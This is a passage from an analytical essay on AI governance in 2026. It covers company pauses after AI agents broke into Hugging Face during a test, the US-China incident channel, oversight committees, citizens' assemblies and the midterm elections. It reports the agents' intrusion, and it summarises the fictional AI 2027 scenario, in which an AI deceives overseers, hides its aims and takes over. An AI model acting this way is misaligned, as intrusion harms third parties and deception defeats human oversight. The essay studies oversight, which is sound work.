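No US agency had to approve either restart. In September, about seven weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into it. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC can investigate under its existing consumer protection and competition powers, so it can start sooner than a new regulator could, but it was not set up to judge whether a training run is safe.

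Under Liu's test for when a government has responded, a formal FTC review would count but a voluntary accord would not. However, the inquiry began too early to show how long the government took to react to the attack.

Trump remained opposed to binding rules. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him rejecting "any form of globalist regulation" at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in November, although he also said "we have to be careful". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wanted lawmakers to pause advanced AI development and said the pause could not wait until 2027.

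### The US-China channel

The United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents about ten weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Their officials had discussed AI during trade talks in September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced the channel and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while Beijing promised it "in November 2026" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

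It is unclear whether that exchange took place. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, but does not mention the channel or a session of the dialogue. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, gave 27 November as the date for the talks. In December, however, The Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, reported that the status of both the dialogue and the channel was unclear. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting at the summit.

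Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this, so it is hard to say what either side promised.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and had it working ten weeks later. The United States and China agreed on their channel much faster, but about ten weeks later, nobody outside the two governments could tell whether it worked.

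A US-China hotline for AI incidents would be useful because, if AI agents got into one country's sensitive infrastructure, the other government would have no clear way to assure it that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack, as the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who will be at each end of the line. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, also wants the two sides to agree on definitions and decide which incidents they must report.

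Governments can share only what they know, even through a well-designed channel. While the attack on Hugging Face was under way, US officials could not have told Beijing whose agents were responsible, because OpenAI itself did not find out until a week later.

### What the reactions say about pacing

The pauses by two frontier companies are evidence for measured pacing, and they count against the claim that competition makes it impossible for such a company to halt its own work. OpenAI began stopping tests on the day of the alert and accepted delays to its most important research, though no regulator forced it to. In September it stopped within a day.

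OpenAI reacted in eight days, which was easily fast enough to keep up with AI capability that doubles every four months. It was far too slow to keep up with running agents, since the attack had ended almost a week before the alert. The pause therefore came too late to limit that attack, though it could help prevent another.

The pauses were also a response to an easy case, because the harm was visible, the attack had embarrassed OpenAI in public, and much of the remedy was ordinary security work that protected the company too. Recursive self-improvement might produce better results without any victim or outage, in which case a company would have to stop while everything appeared to be going well. At a forum in Hong Kong, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that companies may not know beforehand when a model will cross the limits they have set for it, according to The Free Press Journal.

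Gong wants incident reporting to be mandatory. This reform would impose little burden and doesn't depend on agreeing how fast AI should develop, but the Australian case shows its limits. If OpenAI had been required to tell the Australian government within three days of learning about the break-in, the government would have heard between one and five weeks sooner. But at least six weeks had already passed before OpenAI knew, and only better monitoring could have shortened that delay.

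## Boards and expert committees

In each of the 2026 pauses, the company whose models had caused the trouble decided when to stop and when to restart. A committee whose members do not run the company could make that decision instead. People usually complain that committees are slow, but a committee can also reach the wrong decision after long deliberation.

### When a group decides better than its members

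In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed how a group can be right more often than the people in it. His theorem, as Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets it out, concerns a choice between two options that a group settles by majority vote. It assumes that the members are competent, meaning more likely to be right than wrong, and that they judge independently. If *n* members (an odd number) are each right with probability *p*, the chance of a correct majority is

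P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of *n*.

Suppose nine experts vote independently on whether a model is safe to release. If each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 27% of the time, which is worse than asking one expert at random.

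Members of real committees rarely judge independently, because they read the same documents. The last column of the table shows how often the majority is right if all nine members rely on one safety report from the company and that report is misleading one time in five. In this example, each member is right 80% of the time when the report is sound and 30% when it is misleading, which still averages 70%.

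| Members | Independent, each right 70% | Independent, each right 40% | Each right 70%, one shared report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 76% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% | 80% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% | 80% |

When members share one report, adding more members soon stops helping, because even a huge committee will nearly always be wrong if the report is misleading. A second source of evidence would help more than 16 extra experts. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in a paper also called *Jury Theorems*, argue that independence and competence are in fundamental tension. The example shows one form of this tension, since the members' errors are independent once the report is fixed, but members who have a misleading report are no longer competent.

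Shared interests cause a similar problem. Directors who own stock in a company may all favour releasing its product. If that lowers each director's chance of recognising a dangerous model to 40%, a majority vote of nine is less likely to identify the danger than one director alone.

Majority rule also gives equal weight to releasing a dangerous model and delaying a safe one, although the first may be far worse. If any three of nine independent members could block a release, and each judged correctly 70% of the time, they would block more than 99% of dangerous models. They would also block 54% of safe ones, compared with 10% under majority rule. Few companies would accept the three-member rule for every product, but it might be reasonable for the few models that could do irreversible harm.

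### Committees in the laboratory

The economist Alan Blinder served as vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, where a committee sets interest rates. He came away thinking that committees tend towards inertia. Blinder and Morgan (2000) tested that belief on students, most of them from Princeton, in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, the working paper for an article they published in 2005.

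In each of 20 sessions, five students set interest rates for a simulated economy in a computer game, trying to keep unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2%. At some point in the first ten quarters, a change in government spending pushed unemployment up or down, and random noise made the change hard to spot. The students played ten rounds alone and ten as a group, then did both again. They decided half the group rounds by majority vote and half unanimously.

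Groups scored 88.3 out of 100 on average, compared with 85.3 for the same students playing alone. Their first change in the interest rate went in the right direction 90.5% of the time, compared with 84.3% for individuals. Groups took 2.3 quarters to react and individuals took 2.45, which was not a significant difference. In a second experiment, students had to work out whether red or blue balls had become more common in an electronic urn. Groups were right 89.3% of the time and individuals 84.3%, again with no significant difference in how long they waited. Requiring unanimity made little difference in either experiment.

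Blinder and Morgan measured delay by how much information people wanted before deciding, and did not time them. In a footnote they say they are "quite certain" that groups took more time than individuals. The extra time matters a great deal when stopping an agent that is already breaking into a network, but it hardly matters when deciding whether to release a model, because an afternoon of argument is very short compared with a doubling time of four months.

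The groups also improved less than Condorcet's formula predicts. Five independent people who are each right 84.3% of the time should produce a correct majority about 97% of the time. The real groups achieved half that gain or less, probably in part because all five students saw the same misleading numbers. The students also influenced one another. In the urn game, once three or four agreed, the rest nearly always joined them immediately.

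The experiments cannot show how a committee copes with conflicting interests, because everyone in a group earned the same score and nobody had a reason to hide anything. But they are good evidence that discussion need not make a group demand more proof before it acts. In a follow-up, *Leadership in Groups*, Blinder and Morgan found that groups of eight did only slightly better than groups of four, and that appointing a leader did not help. An oversight committee can therefore probably be small, which makes it easier to convene.

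Central bankers can move quickly. The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee normally meets eight times a year, but in March 2020, as COVID spread, it held two unscheduled meetings within two weeks and cut rates at both. It could do this because it already had the authority, staff and data it needed.

### Thirteen days in October

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He gathered about a dozen advisers in secret. On the first day they mostly discussed which targets to bomb, and Kennedy expected to order at least an attack on the missile sites.

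The advisers had several days before the missiles would be ready, and they used the time to find problems with that plan. The air force could not promise to destroy every missile, and the Soviet Union might retaliate against West Berlin. Some advisers objected that a surprise attack would make the United States look like Japan at Pearl Harbor. Kennedy settled on a naval blockade and announced it on 22 October. He could still bomb Cuba if the blockade failed, but he could not have undone a bombing, so the blockade had the option value that Arrow and Fisher later described. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

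The advisers didn't know that there were about 40,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, several times the American estimate, with short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. The case against an attack was therefore stronger than they realised. On 27 October American ships dropped small warning charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. A committee in Washington could choose the blockade but couldn't supervise every encounter at sea.

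So the good outcome owed something to luck as well as to argument. But the discussion changed the president's first choice, and it took only days. If AI capability doubles every four months, it grows by only about 8% in 13 days. A committee that worked at that speed could easily keep up with the development of new models, provided it had Kennedy's power to act on its conclusions.

### OpenAI's board and its safety committee

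In November 2023, four of the six directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that the directors had no duty to increase profits, because Altman had helped design the company to resist market pressure. Microsoft, other investors and the staff, many of whom held valuable equity, demanded his return. He was back in five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

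OpenAI's board acted quickly and had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not keep the company running without its staff and investors. It also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The episode is a poor test of safety oversight, because a law firm's review concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety. But it does show that a board's formal powers may have little effect when the people it depends on refuse to cooperate.

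OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, led by Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, has the final say on releasing new models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). Paul Christiano, a leading AI alignment researcher, joined the committee in September 2026. He said at the time that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of an irreversible loss of control to an acceptable level.

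It is unclear whether the committee has ever blocked a model. GPT-6.1 Astra is the obvious candidate, but *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes that delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The committee may have made the decision, approved it or only been told about it. A final say on releases would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

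The committee also depends on what employees are willing to tell it. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote an open letter to its oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed them for voicing safety concerns, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*, and the public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make employees more cautious, and the committee would then learn less.

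### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a separate body that the company created to influence its board. The five trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They hold a special class of stock that lets them choose some of the directors, and eventually a majority. The company must also notify them of certain actions that could significantly change it or its business.

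The Trust cannot itself stop a release or a training run. In 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap that the Trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, this is still true under the prospectus for Anthropic's public share offering. Trustees who wanted to halt a release or a training run would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

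The Trust would not fully control even its promised majority. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust elects three directors and other shareholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. If the Trust's three directors wanted to delay a model and the other three did not, a director acceptable to the founders would decide. The founders also hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

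Large enough supermajorities of stockholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic designed this as a way to repair an experimental structure. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its membership partly supports this view. Anthropic announced in 2026 that the newest trustee was Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve who knows a great deal about crises and committees but would need others to tell him whether a model was dangerous.

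Anthropic's board also has its own safety and risk committee, which according to The Standard consists of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Neither body is publicly known to have stopped a model. The trustees may still have influenced decisions privately, and managers may be more careful because the trustees can choose directors.

### The White House Accord

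The accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 would give every signatory a committee of this kind. It describes four layers of control: companies monitor their own models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports. The committee must "ensure any issues identified are remediated", according to the text reproduced in the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

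That could mean delaying a release, but the accord does not explicitly give the committee that power or state how often it must meet. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord also adds no legal requirements. The government does not appoint a common auditor, and there is no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards.

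Financial auditing shows why it matters who picks the auditor. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large fees from it, and Enron collapsed in 2001. In response, Congress made independent directors responsible for hiring a listed company's auditor and created a public body to inspect audit firms. The accord has independent directors but nobody to inspect the auditors. An AI auditor also has a harder job than an accountant, since there are no settled rules for judging whether a model is safe. Toner made a similar point on the day of the signing in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), describing the companies as improvising.

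Still, the accord could make it harder for directors to claim ignorance. If a committee did nothing about an auditor's written warning, investigators or a court might later ask why. The outside reports would be more useful if they came from embedded evaluators, who could check what managers told the committee.

### The UN scientific panel

Governments agreed in September 2024 to create an international scientific panel on AI under the United Nations. The General Assembly set its terms in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. Setting it up took 17 months, enough time for about four doublings at AI's recent rate.

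The UN's scientific panel on AI summarises existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. It reports once a year and can update the General Assembly in between, but it does not cover military uses. It has no right to inspect unreleased models and no power to give orders. Because its members come from many countries, governments that distrust American companies may find its reports easier to accept. That could help governments reach an agreement later, but the panel can't stop a dangerous model in the meantime.

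| Body | What it may decide | What it can see | How often it meets | Has it stopped a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI board, 2023 | Could dismiss the chief executive | Largely what managers told it | Not public | No, and its dismissal of Altman lasted five days |
| OpenAI safety committee | Final say on releases | Company reports and staff concerns | Not public | None publicly confirmed |
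| Anthropic's Trust | Chooses some directors, eventually a majority | Notice of certain major actions | Not public | None known |
| Board committees under the accord | Must see that problems are fixed, no explicit veto | Internal and outside audit reports | No set schedule | None known |
| UN panel | Only the content of its reports | Mostly published research | Annual report, with updates | No, it has no such power |

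### A fictional committee

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario based on forecasts, in which an oversight committee faces much greater pressure. An American company called OpenBrain has an AI system, Agent-4, that does most of its research. Hundreds of thousands of copies get through about a year of work every week. The company's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is deceiving people, but no proof. After the story leaks to the press, the government places officials on a committee with the company's leaders. The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is only a few months behind.

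The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee votes six to four to continue, with some quick fixes. The warning signs fade only because Agent-4 has become better at hiding its aims. It designs a successor loyal to itself, and AI eventually kills humanity. In the other, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and finds proof of the deception. The company shuts Agent-4 down and builds safer systems whose reasoning people can read.

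Kokotajlo and his colleagues use the vote to show how ambiguous evidence and fear of a rival could lead informed people to make a fatal decision, even though the committee meets in time and has the power to stop Agent-4. Their happier ending raises another danger, because a handful of people then control the most powerful technology in the world and some are tempted to keep that power. The scenario isn't evidence of how a real committee would vote, but it shows that a committee could fail without being slow.

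### Which failure matters most

Committees can fail because they act too late or know too little, because the people they oversee have captured them, or because nobody has to obey them. One way to compare these failures is to imagine fixing only one of them.

Greater speed would change little. A faster UN panel would still have no power over a company, and OpenAI's board would have gained nothing in 2023 by dismissing Altman a week earlier. Slowness is an obstacle when governments have to create a committee, as when the UN took 17 months to set up its panel. But a committee that already exists and has authority can decide within days.

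Better information would help OpenAI's safety committee most, because it already has a final say on releases. The company could easily provide some of that information by letting any employee write to the committee directly and letting outside evaluators report to it without going through managers. Better information would help Anthropic's trustees less, because even if they learned of a serious danger, they would still have to persuade a board on which the founders may influence the deciding vote.

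Capture is the hardest failure to prove. No public evidence shows that directors or auditors have approved something they knew to be dangerous. The risk is still obvious when a company chooses its own auditor or when its founders can veto a director. The small number of experts adds to the risk, as it does with the embedded evaluators. Christiano, for instance, was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust and later joined OpenAI's board.

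The main weakness of these bodies at present is that they lack power. Four of the five in the table either have no explicit right to stop a model or, like OpenAI's 2023 board, could not make their decision last. The fifth has that right, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it has used it. OpenAI's 2023 board is the only one known to have openly defied a company's management, and it lost to the people who controlled the money and the labour.

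A legal power to block a model would be harder to overcome, because employees can't cancel a statute by threatening to resign. But giving that power to people who know too little could make matters worse, as the 27% figure shows, so information and power need to grow together. The power should also be narrow, because a wrong or corrupt committee can do less harm if it can only stop a release or a training run than if it can tell a company what to build. The company can appeal to a court and resume the work if it wins.

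## Public debate and citizens' assemblies

A committee with good information and the power to block a model still has to decide how much danger is acceptable. Experts can estimate the chance that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, but they have no special authority on whether getting cures sooner is worth that risk, because the answer depends on what people value.

### What the public can add

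Public deliberation, in which people hear evidence and answer each other before deciding, can show what people want once they understand the trade-offs. It can also produce consent, since people who lose an argument after a fair hearing have more reason to accept the result than people who first read about it in the news. Consent matters because towns can refuse to host data centres and workers can refuse to use AI software.

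A wider debate also includes people who don't profit from developing AI quickly. Much of the risk from AI falls on people who own no shares in the companies, and people chosen by lot don't have a product to launch or a campaign to fund.

Amodei argued in September that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that pacing would give it time to debate the question. The argument is strongest for decisions that are hard to reverse. A city can drop a bad AI system for allocating school places after parents complain, but the public might not be able to get rid of an automated army it came to regret.

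Putting off a decision helps only if somebody also pauses the work. The debate also needs an end date, because some people will never agree, and anyone who opposes a rule could otherwise keep asking for more discussion.

### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people drawn by lot to deliberate on a question set by a government or parliament. Organisers first contact a large random sample of the population by letter, by telephone or at the door. Most people decline, so the organisers make a second draw from the volunteers to match the population in age, sex, region and often education. The second draw cannot remove every bias, since people who give up several weekends for politics may differ from those who won't.

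Members of a citizens' assembly spend the first meetings questioning experts, campaigners and people the issue affects, and they usually read submissions from the public. They then argue in small groups, where a trained facilitator keeps a few confident speakers from taking over. They draft recommendations, vote on them and publish a report, and the government says which recommendations it accepts.

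Organisers can influence an assembly's result, particularly when they word the question and choose the speakers. An assembly asked how AI companies should label their products will not show whether the public wants those products built.

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that asking the public to accept an assembly's advice means asking it to defer blindly to a hundred strangers. The members may change their minds after weeks of study, but the rest of the public has not done that study. A referendum afterwards meets much of this objection, because the other voters can then hear the arguments and decide for themselves.

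### Ireland and France

Ireland held such a referendum. Its constitution had banned nearly all abortions since 1983, and politicians had avoided the subject for years. In 2016 the parliament referred the issue to an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a judge. Of the members who voted, 87% wanted to change the ban and 64% wanted to allow abortion for any reason, usually with a time limit. A parliamentary committee examined the assembly's report, and in May 2018 voters removed the ban by 66.4% to 33.6%.

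The French assembly had to find ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. President Macron promised that its proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. When the members delivered 149 proposals, he immediately rejected three, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends. Ministers and parliament then weakened or dropped many of the others. At their last session, in February 2021, the members rated the government's use of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average.

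| | Ireland, abortion | France, climate |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 99 citizens and a chair | 150 citizens |
| Main meetings | Five weekends, November 2016 to April 2017 | Seven sessions, October 2019 to June 2020 |
| What followed | Referendum in May 2018, law in December 2018 | Climate law in August 2021, much weaker than the proposals |
| First meeting to law | 26 months | 23 months |

The Irish members got more of what they had asked for than the French members did, but France had a law sooner, so speed does not explain the difference. The Irish members had answered one question, and a constitutional change had to go to the voters anyway. The French members produced a long list of proposals that ministers could accept or reject one by one, and Macron's promise had no legal force. Irish opinion had also been moving towards reform before the assembly met, so the assembly may have shown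 nervous politicians that change was safe rather than changed public opinion.

Both processes lasted long enough for about six doublings at AI's recent rate. An assembly that slow would be useless for deciding whether a particular model is safe, because the model would be obsolete before the report came out. But its advice on how much risk the public will accept for faster medical progress, or on whether machines should ever command soldiers, would stay relevant for longer.

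### Deliberation about AI

In early 2024, 60 Belgians chosen by lot spent three weekends discussing AI during their country's presidency of the Council of the EU. Much of the later work has used deliberative polls instead. Organisers survey a representative group, let its members discuss balanced briefing papers and question experts, then repeat the survey. The change in answers shows what people think after learning more, and the group doesn't have to agree on recommendations.

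In 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a public forum on AI agents with about 500 people in the United States and India. Several technology companies, including Meta and Microsoft, joined the project. Participants were more willing to use agents for low-risk work than in medicine or finance, where they wanted stronger safeguards. Their answers are useful to a company designing an agent. But like the meeting at Asilomar, the forum had a narrow agenda. It covered how agents should behave but not how fast companies should develop them, and the companies were free to ignore the answers.

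### The Habermas Machine

If people could deliberate in hours rather than months, they might keep up with more of the decisions about AI. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested one way to do this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). They named their AI system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who held that rules are legitimate if the people they affect could agree to them in a fair discussion.

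The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five. Each person wrote a short opinion on a public question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as if they were votes and showed the group the drafts that did best. Members then wrote criticisms of the winning statement, which the system used to revise it.

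Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. Agreement among members rose by about eight percentage points on average. The revised statements gave some weight to critics in the minority as well as to the majority's views. Results were similar with a separate group of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

The human mediators were ordinary participants paid extra to write a good statement, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine can outperform a professional mediator. It also left out much of what makes assemblies slow. Group members did not question witnesses or talk to each other, and nothing checked whether their claims were true, so a mistake the group shared from the start could end up in a well-written statement. The statements also had no consequences for the participants, and people may compromise more easily on a paragraph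 than on a law.

DeepMind has published data and code from the project, so other researchers can test the method. Stanford's forums give software a smaller role, with an automated moderator managing the queue of speakers while people do the arguing. That seems safer for a debate about AI, because DeepMind is a frontier developer and few opponents of the industry would trust one of its models to summarise their objections.

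### A pause of one month

In a note on the Effective Altruism Forum, Forethought proposes a much faster process for governments. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month when AI reached an agreed level, and would hold an international convention during the pause. A panel of experts would decide when AI had reached that level, using AI benchmarks and figures on investment and the economy as guides. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal model weights. Forethought expects the United States to keep most of the control, much as it did when countries founded the United Nations.

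The delegates would draft treaties on AI development and on problems that very fast progress might create, such as new weapons, claims to resources in space, rights for digital beings, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. Forethought wants the pause late enough for politicians to take the danger seriously and for AI to help with the drafting, but before any country becomes far more powerful than the rest. A definite starting point would also give campaigners and politicians something to prepare for, which gradual progress does not provide.

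The pause would sacrifice little. Anthropic has already delayed its next model by at least six weeks, which is longer than the pause would last. At AI's recent growth rate, a one-month halt would mean missing about 19% growth.

But a month is very short for this work. Forethought lists nine subjects, plus any that nobody has thought of yet, so a month leaves about three days for each. The Irish assembly spent five weekends on abortion alone. According to a 2020 review by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, citizens' assemblies took 47 weeks on average from their first meeting to their last, although smaller citizens' juries took about five weeks.

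Diplomats have sometimes worked quickly from prepared drafts. In July 1944, delegates from 44 countries took three weeks at Bretton Woods to agree on the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, after British and American officials had worked on drafts for about two years. The founding conference of the United Nations took two months in 1945, starting from a draft by the great powers, and the Charter took another four months to come into force. Forethought's comparison therefore suggests that a month is too short even when a draft already exists.

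Governments would also have to ratify the treaties, which in the United States requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. If ratification took a year and development resumed in the meantime, capability would double three times before the limits applied. If progress had sped up to one doubling a month, capability would double 12 times, growing about 4,000-fold. According to the note, the convention could extend the pause, and an extension looks necessary.

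So a month might be enough to settle the last disputes in treaties if officials had already drafted them after citizens' assemblies had reported. Forethought seems to expect something like this, since it points out that most of the work on a new constitution often happens before the convention. It also concedes that the strongest alternative is to write the rules now. The note is an unfinished idea that its author does not plan to pursue. A reader also points out in a comment that if AI improves gradually, governments might wait for a threshold that never comes while ordinary harms pile up.

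### What people say about the speed of AI

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points, far smaller than the overall gap between the two answers.

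About eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Competing with China, President Trump's main argument against slowing down, is therefore not a priority for most of the public, although it matters more to Republicans.

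These answers don't amount to a policy. A person can say that AI is moving too fast without having considered how long a delay should last, or whether it would be worth waiting longer for a medicine. Almost everyone can favour "human control" because the phrase rules out so little. Supporters of a 14-day wait and supporters of a permanent ban can both cite the same 64% as backing. Deliberation could show what people would accept.

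### The elections of November 2026

Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress on 3 November 2026, after a campaign dominated by the cost of living and corruption, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026) gives the final Senate result as 56 to 44. The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) reports that Democrats had at least 259 of the 435 House seats by late November.

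AI's part in this is easy to exaggerate. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a panel that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from exit polls that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. Both findings can be true, since many people who chose a candidate mainly because of prices could also have cared about a nearby data centre.

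Voters were much clearer when they could decide on data centres directly. The side opposed to development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, and Democratic and Republican areas voted in much the same way. But the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. Voters also worried about electricity bills and water. The results are good evidence of local resistance to data centres and weaker evidence of support for slowing AI research.

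Groups with a stake in AI rules spent heavily on the midterms. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, which favours stricter regulation and gets some of its money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million. Ten of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules and is backed by the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million. At least 41 of its 48 candidates won, but many had safe seats, so its higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence.

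White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups lost nine of the 12 competitive contests called by the morning after the election. But Leading the Future had already helped defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary in June. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's, won a House seat with help from Public First.

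### Is the obstacle time or power?

As early as 2023, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. California took only 12 months to bring a proposed AI law into force, so Congress has had time to pass a law in response, and slow debate can't be the main reason it hasn't.

This is partly because most voters don't make AI their first concern, while AI companies and investors care about it a great deal. A senator may lose few votes by disappointing the 64%, but may face millions of dollars in hostile advertising for annoying the industry. Voters also don't know which party to reward. In the September poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and those with a preference split almost evenly between the two.

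The rules of Congress help whoever wants to stop a bill. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. If everyone votes, overriding a Trump veto would take at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and, on the November count, about 31 in the House. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and wants AI development to slow down, thinks 60 senators might well support an AI bill but doubts that enough members would vote to override a veto of a strong one.

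Wiblin describes several ways around a presidential veto. Congress could attach money for federal AI testing to a defence bill that the president would find hard to reject, or pass measures with wide support in both parties, perhaps including protection for whistleblowers. Committees could make company staff answer questions under oath about what they are training and which safety tests went badly. Hearings could begin soon after the new Congress meets in January 2027 and would better inform public debate, but none of these measures would let officials stop a dangerous training run.

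He expects that only another shocking incident would produce a large enough majority for that. Such an incident might supply the missing power, but its aftermath would be a poor time to deliberate. By his own account, the public would be angry, many of the newly involved legislators would know little about AI, and politicians would need a very simple message. An assembly that had already met could at least tell politicians what people had wanted when calm.

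In Washington, the main obstacle at present is who holds power. The usual democratic remedy is to elect other people, which takes time. The next president takes office in January 2029, more than 26 months after the 2026 elections. At the recent rate of progress, AI capability would double six times before then.

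## Human approval in systems that act faster than people

Voters choose a president every four years, while a company's AI agents act every few seconds. If an agent makes a mistake, the employee supervising it may be the only person who can prevent the harm.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

People can oversee an AI system by approving each action before it happens, by watching the system with the power to stop it, or by reviewing its actions afterwards. Engineers call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop".

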